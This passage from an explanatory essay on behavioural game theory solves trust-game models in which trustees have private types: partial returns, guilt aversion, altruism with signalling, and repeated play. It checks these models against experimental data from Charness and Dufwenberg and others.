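But x depends on the other player's cutoff, so we have to solve for both cutoffs together. If each player's θ is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, a cutoff of θ* means x = 1 − θ*, and both cutoffs are about 0.239. Huot and Edalat prove that if types are continuously distributed and each player has a strictly dominant action in at least one of the basic games, there is an equilibrium in which nobody randomises.

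They don't discuss the trust game, but its solution has the same form. The trustee's cutoff is 1/2 and the sender's is (1 − 3q)/(2 − 3q). The trust game is easier to solve than the prisoner's dilemma because the trustee's cutoff doesn't depend on the sender's. Once we know how many trustees have θ above 1/2, we know q and can calculate the sender's cutoff.

### Allowing partial returns

The most obvious problem with the model is that its trustees return either everything or nothing. In the dictator game, *Statistical physics of human cooperation* (2017) describes the standard result as two peaks, at giving nothing and giving half, with no peak at giving everything. Trustees in Kovacs and colleagues' experiment favoured two returns, breaking even and equalising earnings. In the double game, these are optimal only for a trustee with θ exactly 1/2, who is indifferent among all returns.

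The cause is linearity, as it was with inequality aversion, and a squared term again helps. We can replace the trustee's social payoff r − 2s with

−(k/2)(r − 2s)²,

where k is a positive number. He now loses social payoff by departing from the fair return in either direction, and large departures hurt him disproportionately. His utility becomes

(1 − θ)(3s − r) − θ(k/2)(r − 2s)².

Returning one more dollar costs him 1 − θ in money and, when r is below 2s, brings a social benefit of θk(2s − r), which shrinks as he approaches the fair return. He stops when the cost and the benefit are equal. Solving for r gives

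r = 2s − (1 − θ)/(θk),

or zero if this is negative. Each trustee with θ above zero aims to return the fair amount less a fixed shortfall, and the shortfall is smaller the more weight he puts on the social payoff. The table shows the returns when k = 1/4 and the money is in dollars.

| Trustee's θ | Shortfall | Return if s = $2 | Return if s = $5 | Return if s = $10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | $1 | $3 | $9 | $19 |
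| 2/3 | $2 | $2 | $8 | $18 |
| 1/2 | $4 | $0 | $6 | $16 |
| 1/3 | $8 | $0 | $2 | $12 |
| 1/4 | $12 | $0 | $0 | $8 |
| 0 | unlimited | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The trustee with θ = 2/3 from the published example now returns $18 of the $30 instead of all of it. His choice now depends on the fair return.

His returns match those of the trustee in the previous section who disliked the square of the gap in earnings, if c = θk/(8(1 − θ)). We cannot tell from returns alone whether he has a social payoff or dislikes being ahead. We also cannot separate θ from k, because a small weight on a steep social payoff produces the same shortfall as a large weight on a gentle one. To estimate θ, a researcher would have to fix k for everyone or use evidence other than returns.

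The new payoff makes testable predictions. No trustee should return more than 2s. Once a trustee starts to return money, he should return two more dollars for each additional dollar sent, so the proportion he returns should rise with s. A trustee who lets the sender break even at one amount should therefore give her a profit at any larger amount. Kovacs and colleagues' data on returns could test this. The peak in their data at the break-even return counts somewhat against the model. Unless many people have the same θ, the formula does not explain the peak, and a personal rule of never leaving the sender worse off seems a more natural explanation.

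Making the trustee more realistic also makes the sender more cautious. Suppose again that her θ is 1/4 and that the trustee has θ = 2/3 with probability q and is otherwise selfish. If she sends $10, her expected utility is

(3/4)(18q − 10) + (1/4)(10) = 13.5q − 5,

so she needs q above 10/27, or about 0.37. In the linear model she needed only 0.22, because the prosocial trustees there were implausibly generous.

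The sender still does best by sending everything or nothing. Because the shortfall is fixed, a small transfer may bring back nothing, while a large one brings back nearly double the amount sent. At q = 0.4, sending $10 gives her a utility of 0.40, keeping everything gives her 0, and sending $5 gives her −0.10. Other mixtures of trustees give the same pattern, since each extra dollar sent brings back at least as much as the one before it. To explain why 40% of people sent exactly half, the model must also give the sender a payoff with diminishing returns. She might be averse to risk, or get less satisfaction from the tenth dollar she entrusts than from the first.

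### Does the social payoff explain trust or assume it?

An obvious criticism of the double game is that it assumes the trust it is meant to explain. The sender's social payoff is the amount she sends. If θ were 1 for both players in the original version, they would send and return everything, because the social game rewards them for doing so. Edalat and colleagues defend the approach by arguing that societies commend trust, and that people want to protect their reputation or live up to their own values. The argument about reputation doesn't apply to Berg and colleagues' experiment, in which decisions were anonymous and each pair met once. That leaves people's values, and saying that people trust because they value trusting explains little.

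The complaint is right about only part of the model. If we remove the sender's social payoff and keep the trustee's, every sender who cares at all about money passes everything when q is above 1/3 and nothing when it is below. Above 1/3, the sender's social payoff therefore makes no difference. She trusts because enough trustees are trustworthy to make sending profitable, so the model explains her trust, although it assumes the trustees' trustworthiness. Below 1/3, sending loses money on average, and only the assumed taste for trusting can explain it. In the population described earlier, where q was 1/4, all of the 60% who sent did so for this reason.

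Having people play both roles, as the previous section suggested, could also test the assumption. A person with θ above 1/2 should return money as a trustee and send everything as a sender, however low q is. Inequality aversion implies nearly the opposite. Suppose the experimenter tells senders that 60% of trustees return 2s and the rest return nothing. In the double game everyone should send, including the people who share as trustees. Under inequality aversion those people should keep their money, and only senders who hardly mind being behind should send it. Without the announcement, trustworthy people might send because they expect others to be like them.

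## Solving the game when the trustee's type is sensitivity to guilt

In the models so far, the trustee's choice depends only on the money and his own tastes. A trustee who dislikes ending up with more than the sender shares the money, whether the sender was sure he would or thought it just likely enough to take the risk. Many people would feel that keeping the money lets down a sender who was sure of them more than one who had doubts. Guilt aversion models this difference by making the trustee's choice depend on what he thinks the sender expected, so we can no longer solve his problem first and the sender's afterwards.

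### How guilt enters utility

Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2007), in *Guilt in Games*, say that one player lets another down if his choice of strategy leaves her with less money than she expected before play began. A player with guilt sensitivity g loses g units of utility for each unit by which he lets the other down:

utility = own money − g · max(what the other expected − what the other got, 0).

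Strictly, they count only the part of her disappointment that he could have prevented. In the minigame he can prevent all of it by sharing.

They call this simple guilt and distinguish it from guilt from blame, in which a player cares how much the other thinks he meant to let her down. In Battigalli and Dufwenberg's example, Cleo has $2, and Ann and Bob can each steal from her. A lone thief gets $2, and two thieves get $1 each. Suppose Cleo expects no theft and Ann and Bob both have g = 1.5. Under simple guilt, a lone thief would gain 2 but feel guilt of 3, so neither steals. Guilt from blame depends on whom Cleo suspects, and she sees only that her money is gone, so she must divide her suspicion between the two. At least one of them gets no more than half of it. That person's guilt from stealing is at most 1.5, which is less than the gain of 2, so stealing is worthwhile. The minigame has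 only one possible culprit, and the models below use simple guilt.

Suppose the sender goes In and believes the trustee will choose Share with probability q. She then expects to earn 2q. If he keeps everything, she gets 0 and is disappointed by 2q, so Keep is worth 4 − 2gq to him. If he shares, she gets 2, which is at least what she expected, so he feels no guilt and Share is worth 2 to him.

He doesn't know q, so he has to estimate it. Let b be his estimate once he has seen her go In. This is a second-order belief, since it concerns her belief about him. Keep is worth 4 − 2gb to him on average, and he shares if 2 is greater than that, which means

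gb > 1.

A trustee with g = 1.5 who thinks the sender was certain he would share (b = 1) values Keep at 1, so he shares. If he thinks she gave Share a probability of 0.6, he values Keep at 2.2 and keeps. The available moves and the money payoffs are the same in both cases. An ordinary game cannot represent this, because its utilities depend only on the players' actions and types. In a psychological game, utility also depends on beliefs. John Geanakoplos, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti introduced these games in 1989, and Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2009) extended them to cover beliefs that players revise during play. The minigame needs this extension because a trustee who sees the sender go In will usually raise his estimate of q.

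### When the sender is known to be selfish

Attanasi, Battigalli and Manzoni (2016), in *Incomplete-Information Models of Guilt Aversion in the Trust Game*, the article that introduced the minigame, solve two versions with private guilt. In the first, everyone knows that senders are selfish, and only the trustee knows his own g. This suits a firm that decides whether to trust a worker. It is less obviously right for an experiment that draws both players from the same population. Attanasi and colleagues reply that being the trustee may be what triggers guilt, though they call the biological evidence for this indirect. (The next section lets senders feel guilt too.)

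A selfish sender goes In only if 2q is at least 1, so a trustee who sees her go In can conclude that q, and therefore b, is at least 1/2. She gave up a sure payoff of 1, so she must have expected at least 1, and he will disappoint her by at least that much if he keeps everything. Since b must lie between 1/2 and 1, we can sort trustees by g.

| Trustee's g | b he needs in order to share | What he does after In |
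|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Above 1, which is impossible | Keeps |
| 1.25 | Above 0.80 | Depends on b |
| 1.5 | Above 0.67 | Depends on b |
| 1.75 | Above 0.57 | Depends on b |
| Above 2 | Below 0.50 is enough | Shares |

The sender's payoff from staying Out affects whether a guilt-averse trustee shares, though it would not affect an inequality-averse one. If that payoff were 1.4, the sender would go In only if q were at least 0.7, so every trustee with g above 1/0.7, or about 1.43, would share. Trustees should therefore share more often when the sender has given up more to trust them, although gratitude for her sacrifice could have the same effect.

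### The example with two types

Attanasi and colleagues start with a case in which the trustee's g is either low (below 1) or high (above 2). Each sender assigns a probability t to high g. Senders' values of t range from 0 to 1, and trustees don't know their sender's t.

In any equilibrium where at least some senders go In, the trustee knows that b is at least 1/2, so a high-guilt trustee shares and a low-guilt one keeps, whatever else they believe. The sender can work this out, so her probability of Share, q, equals her probability of high guilt, t. She goes In if t is above 1/2 and stays Out if it is below.

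This solution doesn't depend on the trustee's exact estimate of q. If he thinks every value of t is equally likely, his estimate is 1/2 before play and rises to 3/4 once he sees her go In, because he then knows that t is above 1/2.

Trustees may also disagree about senders. In the working paper of the same title, Attanasi, Battigalli and Manzoni (2015) give each trustee a number e between 0 and 1. With probability e he thinks that t is spread evenly between 3/4 and 1, and otherwise that it is spread evenly between 0 and 1. After In, his estimate is

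b = (3 + 4e) / (4 + 4e),

which rises from 0.75 at e = 0 to 0.875 at e = 1. Now add a few trustees with g = 1.25, too few to affect anyone else's calculation. They need b above 0.8, which requires e above 1/4. Two of them can have the same g and still act differently, because one thinks that senders are more hopeful than the other does. A trustee's private type in this model therefore has two parts, his sensitivity to guilt and his beliefs about senders.

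### Many levels of guilt

The article's Proposition 1 covers the general case, in which g can take any value in a range that starts below 1 and ends above 2. It assumes that we can rank senders by optimism, so that a more optimistic sender gives more weight to high values of g, and that we can rank trustees by how optimistic they think senders are. It also assumes that senders treat a trustee's guilt and his beliefs as independent. Every equilibrium with some trust then has the same form:

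- Senders above a certain level of optimism go In, and those below it stay Out. The sender at the cutoff has q = 1/2. Anyone who thinks it more likely than not that g is above 2 goes In, and anyone who thinks it more likely than not that g is below 1 stays Out.
- A trustee shares if his g is above 1/b. This cutoff is never higher than 2, and it is lower for trustees who think that senders are more optimistic.

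The two cutoffs depend on each other. If more middling trustees share, q rises for every sender, so less optimistic senders also go In. The trustee's b depends on which senders go In and on how confident they are, and b determines whether middling trustees share.

The game can have more than one equilibrium with trust. Suppose a sender with optimism t thinks the trustee has g above 2 with probability 3t/4, g = 1.5 with probability t/4, and g below 1 otherwise. Trustees think t is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

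If the middling trustees share, then q = t and senders go In when t is above 1/2. The average q among those who go In is 0.75, so gb for a middling trustee is 1.125 and he wants to share, as assumed. If the middling trustees keep, then q = 3t/4 and senders go In only when t is above 2/3. The average q among those senders is 0.625, so gb is about 0.94 and a middling trustee wants to keep, as assumed. Both outcomes are therefore equilibria. If trustees are right about how t is distributed, half of senders go In under the first equilibrium and a third under the second, even though tastes and beliefs about g are the same in both.

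### The equilibrium with no trust

The game also always has an equilibrium in which every sender stays Out and every trustee plans to keep. Each sender is certain that the trustee would keep, so Out is her best choice. The trustee never expects to see In, so Bayes' rule does not determine what he believes if he does. He may believe that the sender expected nothing from him. Then b = 0, so gb = 0 and he keeps however large his g is.

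The first section described a similar equilibrium for trustees who simply prefer to share. Perfect Bayesian equilibrium ruled it out because such a trustee would share if his turn ever came. It does not rule this one out, because a trustee with g = 10 wants to share only if he thinks the sender was counting on him, and in this equilibrium he thinks she was not. Attanasi and colleagues show that the equilibrium survives in every version of the minigame with guilt, whatever the players believe about each other's types.

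The equilibrium with no trust can be ruled out by forward induction, which requires a player to explain an unexpected move as a rational one whenever he can. A selfish sender who expected the trustee to keep would stay Out. If she unexpectedly goes In and the trustee assumes that she acted rationally, he must conclude that she gave Share a probability of at least 1/2. His b is then at least 1/2, so he shares if his g is above 2. A sender who foresees this and thinks that g is probably above 2 goes In, so the equilibrium no longer holds. The argument requires some senders to be that optimistic, which the article assumes.

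But the trustee could also decide that the sender meant to stay Out and pressed the wrong button. In that case she expected nothing, so he does not let her down by keeping the money. Perfect Bayesian equilibrium allows either explanation. Forward induction seems the more natural reading of a deliberate choice in a game this simple, though it also requires the trustee to be sure that the sender is selfish.

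The evidence on what trustees infer gives little support to forward induction. Attanasi and colleagues look at data from an experiment by Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg (2006), who asked trustees what they thought senders expected. A selfish sender in the first control treatment needed a probability of at least 1/2 to go In, but only 19 of 45 trustees (42%) had a b above that. In a second treatment, where staying Out paid more and she needed 7/10, only 15 of 48 (31%) did. The other trustees may have failed to draw the inference, or they may have suspected that senders had motives other than money. But their answers don't support the equilibrium with no trust, because it requires all senders to stay Out, and in experiments many go In.

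In equilibria where some senders go In, we don't need to assume forward induction separately. The trustee expects In with positive probability, so he can use Bayes' rule to reach the same conclusion, that b is at least 1/2.

### Why senders need different priors

Attanasi and colleagues drop the assumption of an objective common prior, under which all players start from the true distribution of types in the population. Experimenters match players at random, so a sender can't infer the trustee's type from her own. If all senders started from the true distribution, they would all have the same q and, unless they were exactly indifferent, make the same choice. Likewise, all trustees would have the same b.

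In the two-type example, let h be the true share of high-guilt trustees. If everyone knew h, t would equal h for every sender, and the game would reduce to the simple game of the first section, with h in place of q.

People's stated beliefs are very different from this. Attanasi, Battigalli and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosure of belief–dependent preferences in a trust game*, asked senders who knew nothing about their partners what percentage of trustees would share. About 23% said none would and 1% said all would. The standard deviation of the answers was 89% of their mean. Trustees' guesses about these answers varied just as much.

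It seems simpler to accept that strangers start with different opinions about each other than to keep the common prior and explain the spread in some other way, for example by careless reporting of beliefs. Correlation between paired players' types would let a sender learn something about her partner from her own type, but random matching rules this out. Letting opinions differ means that each sender has her own prior over g, and each trustee has his own beliefs about senders' priors. Everyone still knows what each type would do, but players can be wrong about how common the types are.

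### What a subjective equilibrium can predict

The two-type example implies that the fraction of senders who go In equals the fraction who think high guilt is more likely than low guilt, and that the fraction of trustees who share equals the fraction who actually have high guilt. The model does not connect these two fractions. Suppose that 60% of senders think high guilt is more likely, but only 25% of trustees have it. Then 60% of senders go In and earn 0.5 on average, when they could have had 1 by staying Out. Cox and Deck's experiment had this pattern. Subjective priors can explain both why their senders disagreed and why sending lost money on average, but they would fit the opposite result just as easily, so they explain little unless the experimenter measures beliefs separately.

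Some of the model's predictions don't depend on the numbers. Choices and beliefs should both vary, and many people should hold beliefs well away from 0 and 1. Senders with a higher q should be more likely to go In. Under random matching, a sender's choice should be unrelated to her partner's g.

Trustees with a higher b should also be more likely to share, provided that b and g are unrelated across people. Charness and Dufwenberg found this correlation, but b and g may be related. People often assume that others resemble them, so guilt-prone trustees may think senders expect trustees to be guilt-prone, which would raise their b. Some of the correlation would then come from differences in g rather than from the effect of b on a given person, making it weaker evidence for guilt. Vanberg (2008) and Ellingsen and colleagues (2010) question whether guilt aversion explains trustees' behaviour at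 all.

Equilibrium alone implies very little of this if we place no restrictions on what senders believe about types. Attanasi and colleagues (2025) show this for a related utility function. Under forward induction, trustees with very low guilt sensitivity keep, those with very high sensitivity share, and those in between may do either. A sender may go In or stay Out, as long as her choice is consistent with her own q. The more detailed predictions all need assumptions about how beliefs vary, such as the rankings in Proposition 1.

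Attanasi and colleagues offer their equilibrium as an account of how people reason in a game they play once or a few times, as in most trust experiments. It doesn't describe where people would end up after long practice. A sender who went In many times with different partners would find out how many trustees share, and her beliefs would have to match. But a sender who was too pessimistic and always stayed Out would see no trustee's choice and might never correct her mistake. Economists use a different concept for such cases, self-confirming equilibrium, in which beliefs need only be consistent with what players observe.

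### When both players know g

In their original theory, Battigalli and Dufwenberg assume that everyone knows everyone's guilt sensitivity, though they call this assumption "clearly farfetched". The theory is still a useful comparison because it separates the effect of guilt from the effect of guilt sensitivity being private.

If both players know g and neither randomises, the sender's q must be 1 or 0, since she can predict what the trustee will do. Trust is an equilibrium if and only if g is at least 1. The sender goes In because she is certain that the trustee will share. He knows she is certain, so b = 1 and he prefers to share. There is also an equilibrium with no trust, which forward induction eliminates if g is above 2, but not if g is between 1 and 2. For example, a trustee with g = 1.5 who sees an unexpected In may form the belief b = 0.6, which is consistent with a rational sender,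 and he would then keep.

| Trustee's g | Hidden, with some senders trusting | Known to both players |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Optimistic senders go In and he keeps | Out |
| Between 1 and 2 | Optimistic senders go In and he shares if b is above 1/g | Either In and Share, or Out |
| Above 2 | Optimistic senders go In and he shares | In and Share, if we accept forward induction |

Hiding g matters most for how middling trustees behave. If a trustee has g = 1.25 and both players know it, they can reach the equilibrium with trust, where b is 1 and he shares. If his g is hidden and he thinks t is equally likely to take any value, b is only 0.75, gb is about 0.94, and he keeps. He is no less sensitive to guilt than before, but he now supposes that the sender had doubts about him, so he would disappoint her less. The 2025 article reaches the same conclusion for moderately guilt-averse trustees.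 It assumes that players who know g settle on whichever equilibrium is better for both, and its exact boundaries differ because its utility function also includes reciprocity and makes guilt grow with the square of the disappointment. (The article also reports an experiment that revealed trustees' answers about guilt to senders.)

Secrecy also helps low-guilt trustees and hurts high-guilt ones. Suppose half of senders have t above 1/2. A low-guilt trustee gets 4 from these senders and 1 from the others, or 2.5 on average, but would get only 1 if senders knew his type. A high-guilt trustee gets 2 from the first group and 1 from the second, or 1.5 on average, but would get 2 every time if senders knew his type. The high-guilt trustee would therefore gain from revealing his type. But a low-guilt trustee would gain from being mistaken for a high-guilt one, so a sender has little reason to believe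 a trustee who merely says he is high-guilt.

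## Solving the game when the trustee cares about the sender's type

In a one-shot game, the sender has no moves left when the trustee chooses. The trustee has the same money and the same choices whether she was generous, hopeful or careless, so her private type can affect his choice only if he cares why she sent the money. In the double game he did not care. In the guilt model he cared what she expected, but everyone knew that she was selfish, so she could have had only one reason to go In.

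When senders differ in their tastes, a sender could choose In for several reasons. Her reason matters to a guilt-averse trustee because it shows how much she was counting on him, and to a trustee who is kinder to kind people because it shows how kind she is.

### Guilt on both sides

Attanasi and colleagues cover the guilt-averse trustee in their second model, where the sender may feel guilt too. She can disappoint the trustee only by staying Out. Suppose he expected her to go In with probability p. If he planned to keep everything, he expected to earn (1 − p) + 4p = 1 + 3p. Out leaves him with 1, so he is disappointed by 3p. If he planned to share, he is disappointed by only p. Let D be the disappointment that the sender expects to cause. Out is then worth 1 − gD to her and In is worth 2q, so she goes In if

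2q + gD > 1.

When g = 0, this is the selfish sender's condition, q above 1/2. A guilt-prone sender may go In at a much lower q, so a trustee who sees In can no longer conclude that she expected him to share. For the same reason, the forward-induction argument against the equilibrium with no trust no longer works.

To keep the model manageable, Attanasi and colleagues allow only two levels of guilt, zero and a single value above 1. Each player assigns a probability t to the other being guilt-prone. This probability varies across players from 0 to 1. Everyone has the same belief about how the other player's t is distributed, and the mean of that distribution is above 1/3.

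Their Proposition 2 describes an equilibrium in which every guilt-prone sender goes In, every selfish sender stays Out, and every trustee keeps. A trustee expects In with probability t and plans to keep, so Out would disappoint him by 3t. If g = 1.5 and the mean of t is 1/2, the average disappointment is 1.5, and a guilt-prone sender values Out at 1 − 1.5 × 1.5 = −1.25. She is certain that the trustee will keep everything, so she values In at 0, but she still prefers it to Out. The trustee knows that she expected nothing from him, so his b is zero and he keeps without guilt, however large his g.

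In this equilibrium, the same guilt-prone person gives away her money as a sender and keeps everything as a trustee. The equilibrium also depends on a questionable feature of the guilt formula, which counts every disappointed expectation, however unreasonable. The sender gives up a sure payoff to avoid disappointing someone who hoped to exploit her. If she felt guilty only about disappointing trustees who meant to share, she would stay Out.

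### When only some guilt-prone trustees share

Proposition 3 covers equilibria in which trustees behave differently from one another. Senders go In if their t is high enough, and guilt-prone senders need a lower t than selfish ones. Selfish trustees keep, but guilt-prone trustees share if their t is low and, surprisingly, only then. A trustee with a high t thinks most senders are guilt-prone, so he supposes that this one went In out of guilt and expected little from him. If his t is low, he thinks most senders are selfish and supposes that she went In for the money and was counting on him.

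Suppose g is 2.5 for guilt-prone players and everyone thinks the other player's t is equally likely to take any value. In one equilibrium, guilt-prone trustees share if their t is below 3/4. A sender's q is then three quarters of her t, so selfish senders go In if their t is above 2/3. All guilt-prone senders go In. The average q is 0.625 among the selfish senders who go In and 0.375 among the guilt-prone ones. The trustee's b is the average of these two numbers, weighted by how likely he thinks each kind of sender is after seeing In.

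| Trustee's t | Chance that a sender who went In is guilt-prone | b | gb | If guilt-prone, he |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.63 | 1.56 | Shares |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.25 | Shares |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 1.09 | Shares |
| 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 1.00 | Is indifferent |
| 1 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.94 | Keeps |

The weights in the second column follow Bayes' rule. The article's formula for b instead uses the trustee's original t as the weight, which does not account for guilt-prone senders going In more often than selfish ones. Using Bayes' rule lowers b, but b is still lower when t is higher, as in Proposition 3.

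This equilibrium is fragile. If slightly more trustees shared, every sender's q would rise, b would rise with it, and still more trustees would want to share. The same numbers also support the equilibrium in which every trustee keeps, and another in which every guilt-prone trustee shares.

### What trustees thought senders expected

The second model may explain a result that the first could not. In *Promises & Partnership*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) used a minigame in which each player got $5 if the sender chose Out. If she chose In, the trustee could keep $14 and leave her nothing, or take $10 and give her a 5/6 chance of $12, which is worth $10 on average. After everyone had chosen, senders guessed what percentage of trustees had taken the $10, and trustees guessed the average guess of the senders who had chosen In. A guess within five percentage points earned $5.

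As the previous section reported, most trustees did not estimate that average to be above the level a selfish sender would need, either here or in a treatment where Out paid $7. In the example above, any trustee with t above 1/4 has b below 1/2, but many of these trustees still share. Attanasi and colleagues suggest that the trustees in the experiment may have reasoned similarly.

The senders' own guesses show that the trustees had good reason for doubt.

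| | Out pays $5 | Out pays $7 |
|---|---|---|
| Senders who went In | 25 of 45 | 11 of 48 |
| Their average guess of trustees' cooperation | 51% | 36% |
| Guess a selfish sender needs | 50% | 70% |
| Trustees' average estimate of that guess | 46% | 44% |
| Trustees who cooperated | 44% | 25% |

When Out paid $7, the guesses of senders who went In implied that they expected about $3.57 on average. The sample is only eleven people, and some may have guessed carelessly, but the gap is too large for the senders to have been selfish and believed their own guesses. If anything, trustees in this treatment overestimated what senders expected.

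None of this shows that the senders' motive was guilt. An altruist would also go In at these odds if she valued a dollar for the trustee at about 62 cents, and so would someone with a strong enough taste for trusting. To test for guilt, Attanasi and colleagues propose asking senders how much they think Out would disappoint the trustee. Guilt-prone senders should go In more often when they expect Out to cause more disappointment. Experimenters had not been collecting these beliefs.

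The strong link between b and sharing also fits poorly with guilt on both sides. When Out paid $7, trustees who cooperated gave an average estimate of 69%, against 42% for those who did not. If guilt-prone people assume that others are like them, guilt-prone trustees should attribute In to guilt and have a low b, which would weaken the link. Either people did not project their own guilt onto senders, or most trustees thought senders were motivated by money.

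### Being kinder to kind people

In Levine (1998), in *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, the trustee cares about the sender's character and not her expectations. A player maximises

own money + w · (the other's money), where w = (a + λa′) / (1 + λ).

Here a is the player's own altruism and a′ is their estimate of the other player's. Both lie between −1 and 1, and negative values mean spite. The number λ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the other player's altruism matters to them. When λ = 0, this is the pure altruism model of the earlier sections. When λ is above zero, each player's choice is also a signal, because it may reveal their a and so affect how the other player treats them.

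Levine introduced λ to explain the ultimatum game, in which one player demands part of $10 and the other accepts or rejects. Rejection leaves both with nothing. In the data he used, people rejected demands of around $7 about 35% of the time. With λ = 0, the middle group of players would be indifferent between accepting $3 and rejecting it only if their a was −3/7. But a proposer that spiteful would do better by demanding $7 (worth 3.71 to her) than $6 (worth 3.43), and most of the group demanded about $6. If λ is positive, a milder person can reject a greedy demand because of what it reveals about the person making it. Levine settled on λ = 0.45 and three types of people:

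| Type | a | Share of people | w towards an altruist | w towards a normal player | w towards a spiteful player |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 0.29 | 28% | 0.29 | 0.13 | −0.08 |
| Normal | −0.22 | 52% | −0.06 | −0.22 | −0.43 |
| Spiteful | −0.90 | 20% | −0.53 | −0.69 | −0.90 |

These estimates imply that 72% of people would pay to reduce an average stranger's earnings, which is hard to believe given how readily people send and return money in trust experiments.

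The model predicts play in the trust game itself poorly. The weight w is an average of a and a′, so it is always below 1. The trustee therefore returns nothing, like the pure altruists earlier, even to a sender he knows is an altruist. A sender who foresees this passes money only if her w is above 1/3. An altruistic sender facing an average trustee has w = 0.13, so she sends nothing either, and Levine's population would play the investment game exactly as selfish players do.

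It would also fail to cooperate in Charness and Dufwenberg's game, where cooperation costs the trustee $4 and gives the sender $10, so he cooperates only if w is above 0.4. The highest weight in the table is 0.29, which Levine took from a game where each dollar a player gave up was worth $3.50 to the other.

### Would selfish senders imitate altruists?

The sender's character can matter if giving back creates value. Suppose the experimenter doubles what the trustee returns, so Share costs him 1 unit and gives the sender 2. She then has 2 and he has 3, and the other payoffs are as before. He shares if w is above 1/2. Levine's types would still keep the money, so suppose a kinder population with λ = 0.5, in which some people are altruists with a = 0.6 and the rest are selfish, with a = 0. The selfish types still care a little about people they believe to be altruists.

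An altruistic trustee who thinks his sender is an altruist with probability z has

w = (0.6 + 0.5 × 0.6z) / 1.5 = 0.4 + 0.2z.

He shares if z is above 1/2. A selfish trustee's w is at most 0.2, so he always keeps.

An altruistic sender goes In whatever she expects the trustee to do. Even if he keeps, she gives up only 1 unit and he gains 3, which are worth at least 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 to her. If selfish senders stayed Out, the trustee would know that any sender who went In was an altruist, and every altruistic trustee would share.

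But that would make In attractive to selfish senders too. Let h be the share of altruists in the population. If all altruistic trustees share, In is worth 2.6h to a selfish sender and Out is worth 1 + 0.2h. Both values include the weight of 0.2 she puts on an altruistic trustee's money. She imitates the altruists if h is above 5/12, or about 42%.

| Altruists in the population | Selfish senders who go In | Chance that In came from an altruist | Altruistic trustees who share | q |
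|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | None | 100% | All | 0.30 |
| 45% | 82% | 50% | 90% | 0.41 |
| 60% | All | 60% | All | 0.60 |

Selfish senders' imitation of altruists makes altruistic trustees less likely to share only when the proportion of altruists is between 5/12 and 1/2. Below that range, selfish senders don't imitate altruists because too few trustees would share. Above it, every selfish sender goes In, so going In reveals nothing about the sender's type, but altruistic trustees still share because a random sender is probably an altruist. Within the range, selfish senders go In just often enough to make altruistic trustees indifferent between sharing and keeping, and some of those trustees keep.

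The damage is much greater if the two roles come from different populations. Suppose 80% of trustees are altruists but only 20% of senders are. If all altruistic trustees shared, every selfish sender would go In, and the trustees would then have no reason to share. In equilibrium, a quarter of selfish senders go In, and only 36% of altruistic trustees share. The sender's q is 0.29, although 80% of trustees would share with someone they knew to be an altruist.

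Each of these cases has only one perfect Bayesian equilibrium, because altruistic senders always go In. Signalling games often have several. Levine, for example, found two further equilibria of the ultimatum game at his own estimates, one in which everyone demands $7 and one in which everyone demands $8.

Experimental results conflict on whether a helpful act is a weaker signal of altruism when the first mover may have had a selfish motive. In two experiments in Orhun's *Perceived motives and reciprocity* (2018), people repaid the same helpful act less generously when the first mover was more likely to have had a strategic reason for it. Orhun's seminar abstract, *Reciprocating to Strategic Kindness*, adds that they also thought the first mover was less altruistic, as Levine's model requires. Johnsen and Kvaløy similarly found more cooperation when players did not know that they would meet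 again, and so had no reputation to protect.

Strassmair (2009), in *Can intentions spoil the kindness of a gift?*, varied the probability that the trustee would be able to repay the sender. If the prospect of a reward made sending look less kind, trustees should have been less generous when repayment was more likely, but her results suggest that sending looked no less kind.

Toussaert (2017), in *Intention-based reciprocity and signaling of intentions*, added noise to the game, which made trust harder to signal. Trust formed less easily, and players' beliefs became more pessimistic. This is consistent with a trustee who cares why he received the money, but we can't tell from it whether he cares about the sender's character or her expectations.

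### Why the order of moves matters

Hashidate's two equilibria in the prisoner's dilemma don't depend on guilt or signalling. In his example, each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets −2 and the defector gets 2. Players are pure altruists, and each player's a is equally likely to take any value between 1/3 and 1.

Against a certain cooperator, cooperating is worth 1 + a and defecting 2 − 2a, so a player cooperates if a is above 1/3. Against a certain defector, she cooperates only if a is above 1. If she thinks the other will cooperate with probability x, her cutoff is

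a > (2 − x) / (2 + x).

The share of players above this cutoff is 3x/(2 + x), and in equilibrium it must equal x. The only solutions are x = 0, where everyone expects defection and nobody is altruistic enough to cooperate, and x = 1, where everyone expects cooperation and is altruistic enough to cooperate. The equilibrium at x = 0 is unstable. If players expected even 1% of others to cooperate, about 1.5% would want to, and repeating the calculation brings x ever closer to 1.

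If the second player sees the first player's move, as a trustee does, he no longer needs x. He cooperates after cooperation, since his a is above 1/3, and defects after defection, since his a is below 1. His plan does not depend on what he thinks the first player expects. The first player can predict this plan, so she compares 1 + a from cooperating with 0 from defecting, and cooperates. With the same payoffs and prior, the only perfect Bayesian equilibrium is now full cooperation, apart from borderline types who are indifferent.

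Hashidate's argument therefore fails at the step where each player's cutoff depends on a guess about the other's action. When the trustee moves second, only the sender has to guess, so the two equations for the players' beliefs reduce to a single calculation of q.

Seeing the first move does not always lead to cooperation. In the original minigame, people with these same values of a would all go In as senders and all keep as trustees. For the game to have several equilibria with trust again, the trustee's payoff must once more depend on something he cannot see, such as what the sender expected of him.

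## Solving the repeated game with a hidden trustworthy type

A selfish trustee who plays only once has no reason to care what the sender thinks of him. If he will meet her again, her opinion affects how much money he makes, because she goes In only when she thinks he will probably share. He may therefore share for a while, even though he would earn more in each of those rounds by keeping. In this section the sender is selfish and both players know it, so only the trustee's type is private.

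### When both players know the trustee is selfish

Suppose two people play the minigame five times and know there will be no sixth round. Round 5 is the same as the one-shot game, so the sender stays Out. In round 4 the trustee has no reason to share, because the sender will stay Out in round 5 whatever he does, so she stays Out in round 4 too. The same reasoning applies to rounds 3, 2 and 1. Each player earns 5 in total, whereas five rounds of In and Share would have given each 10.

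Adding more rounds doesn't help, since the backward-induction argument starts from the last round however far away it is. If there is no known last round, the argument doesn't apply, and even a selfish trustee may share because the sender would otherwise stop trusting him.

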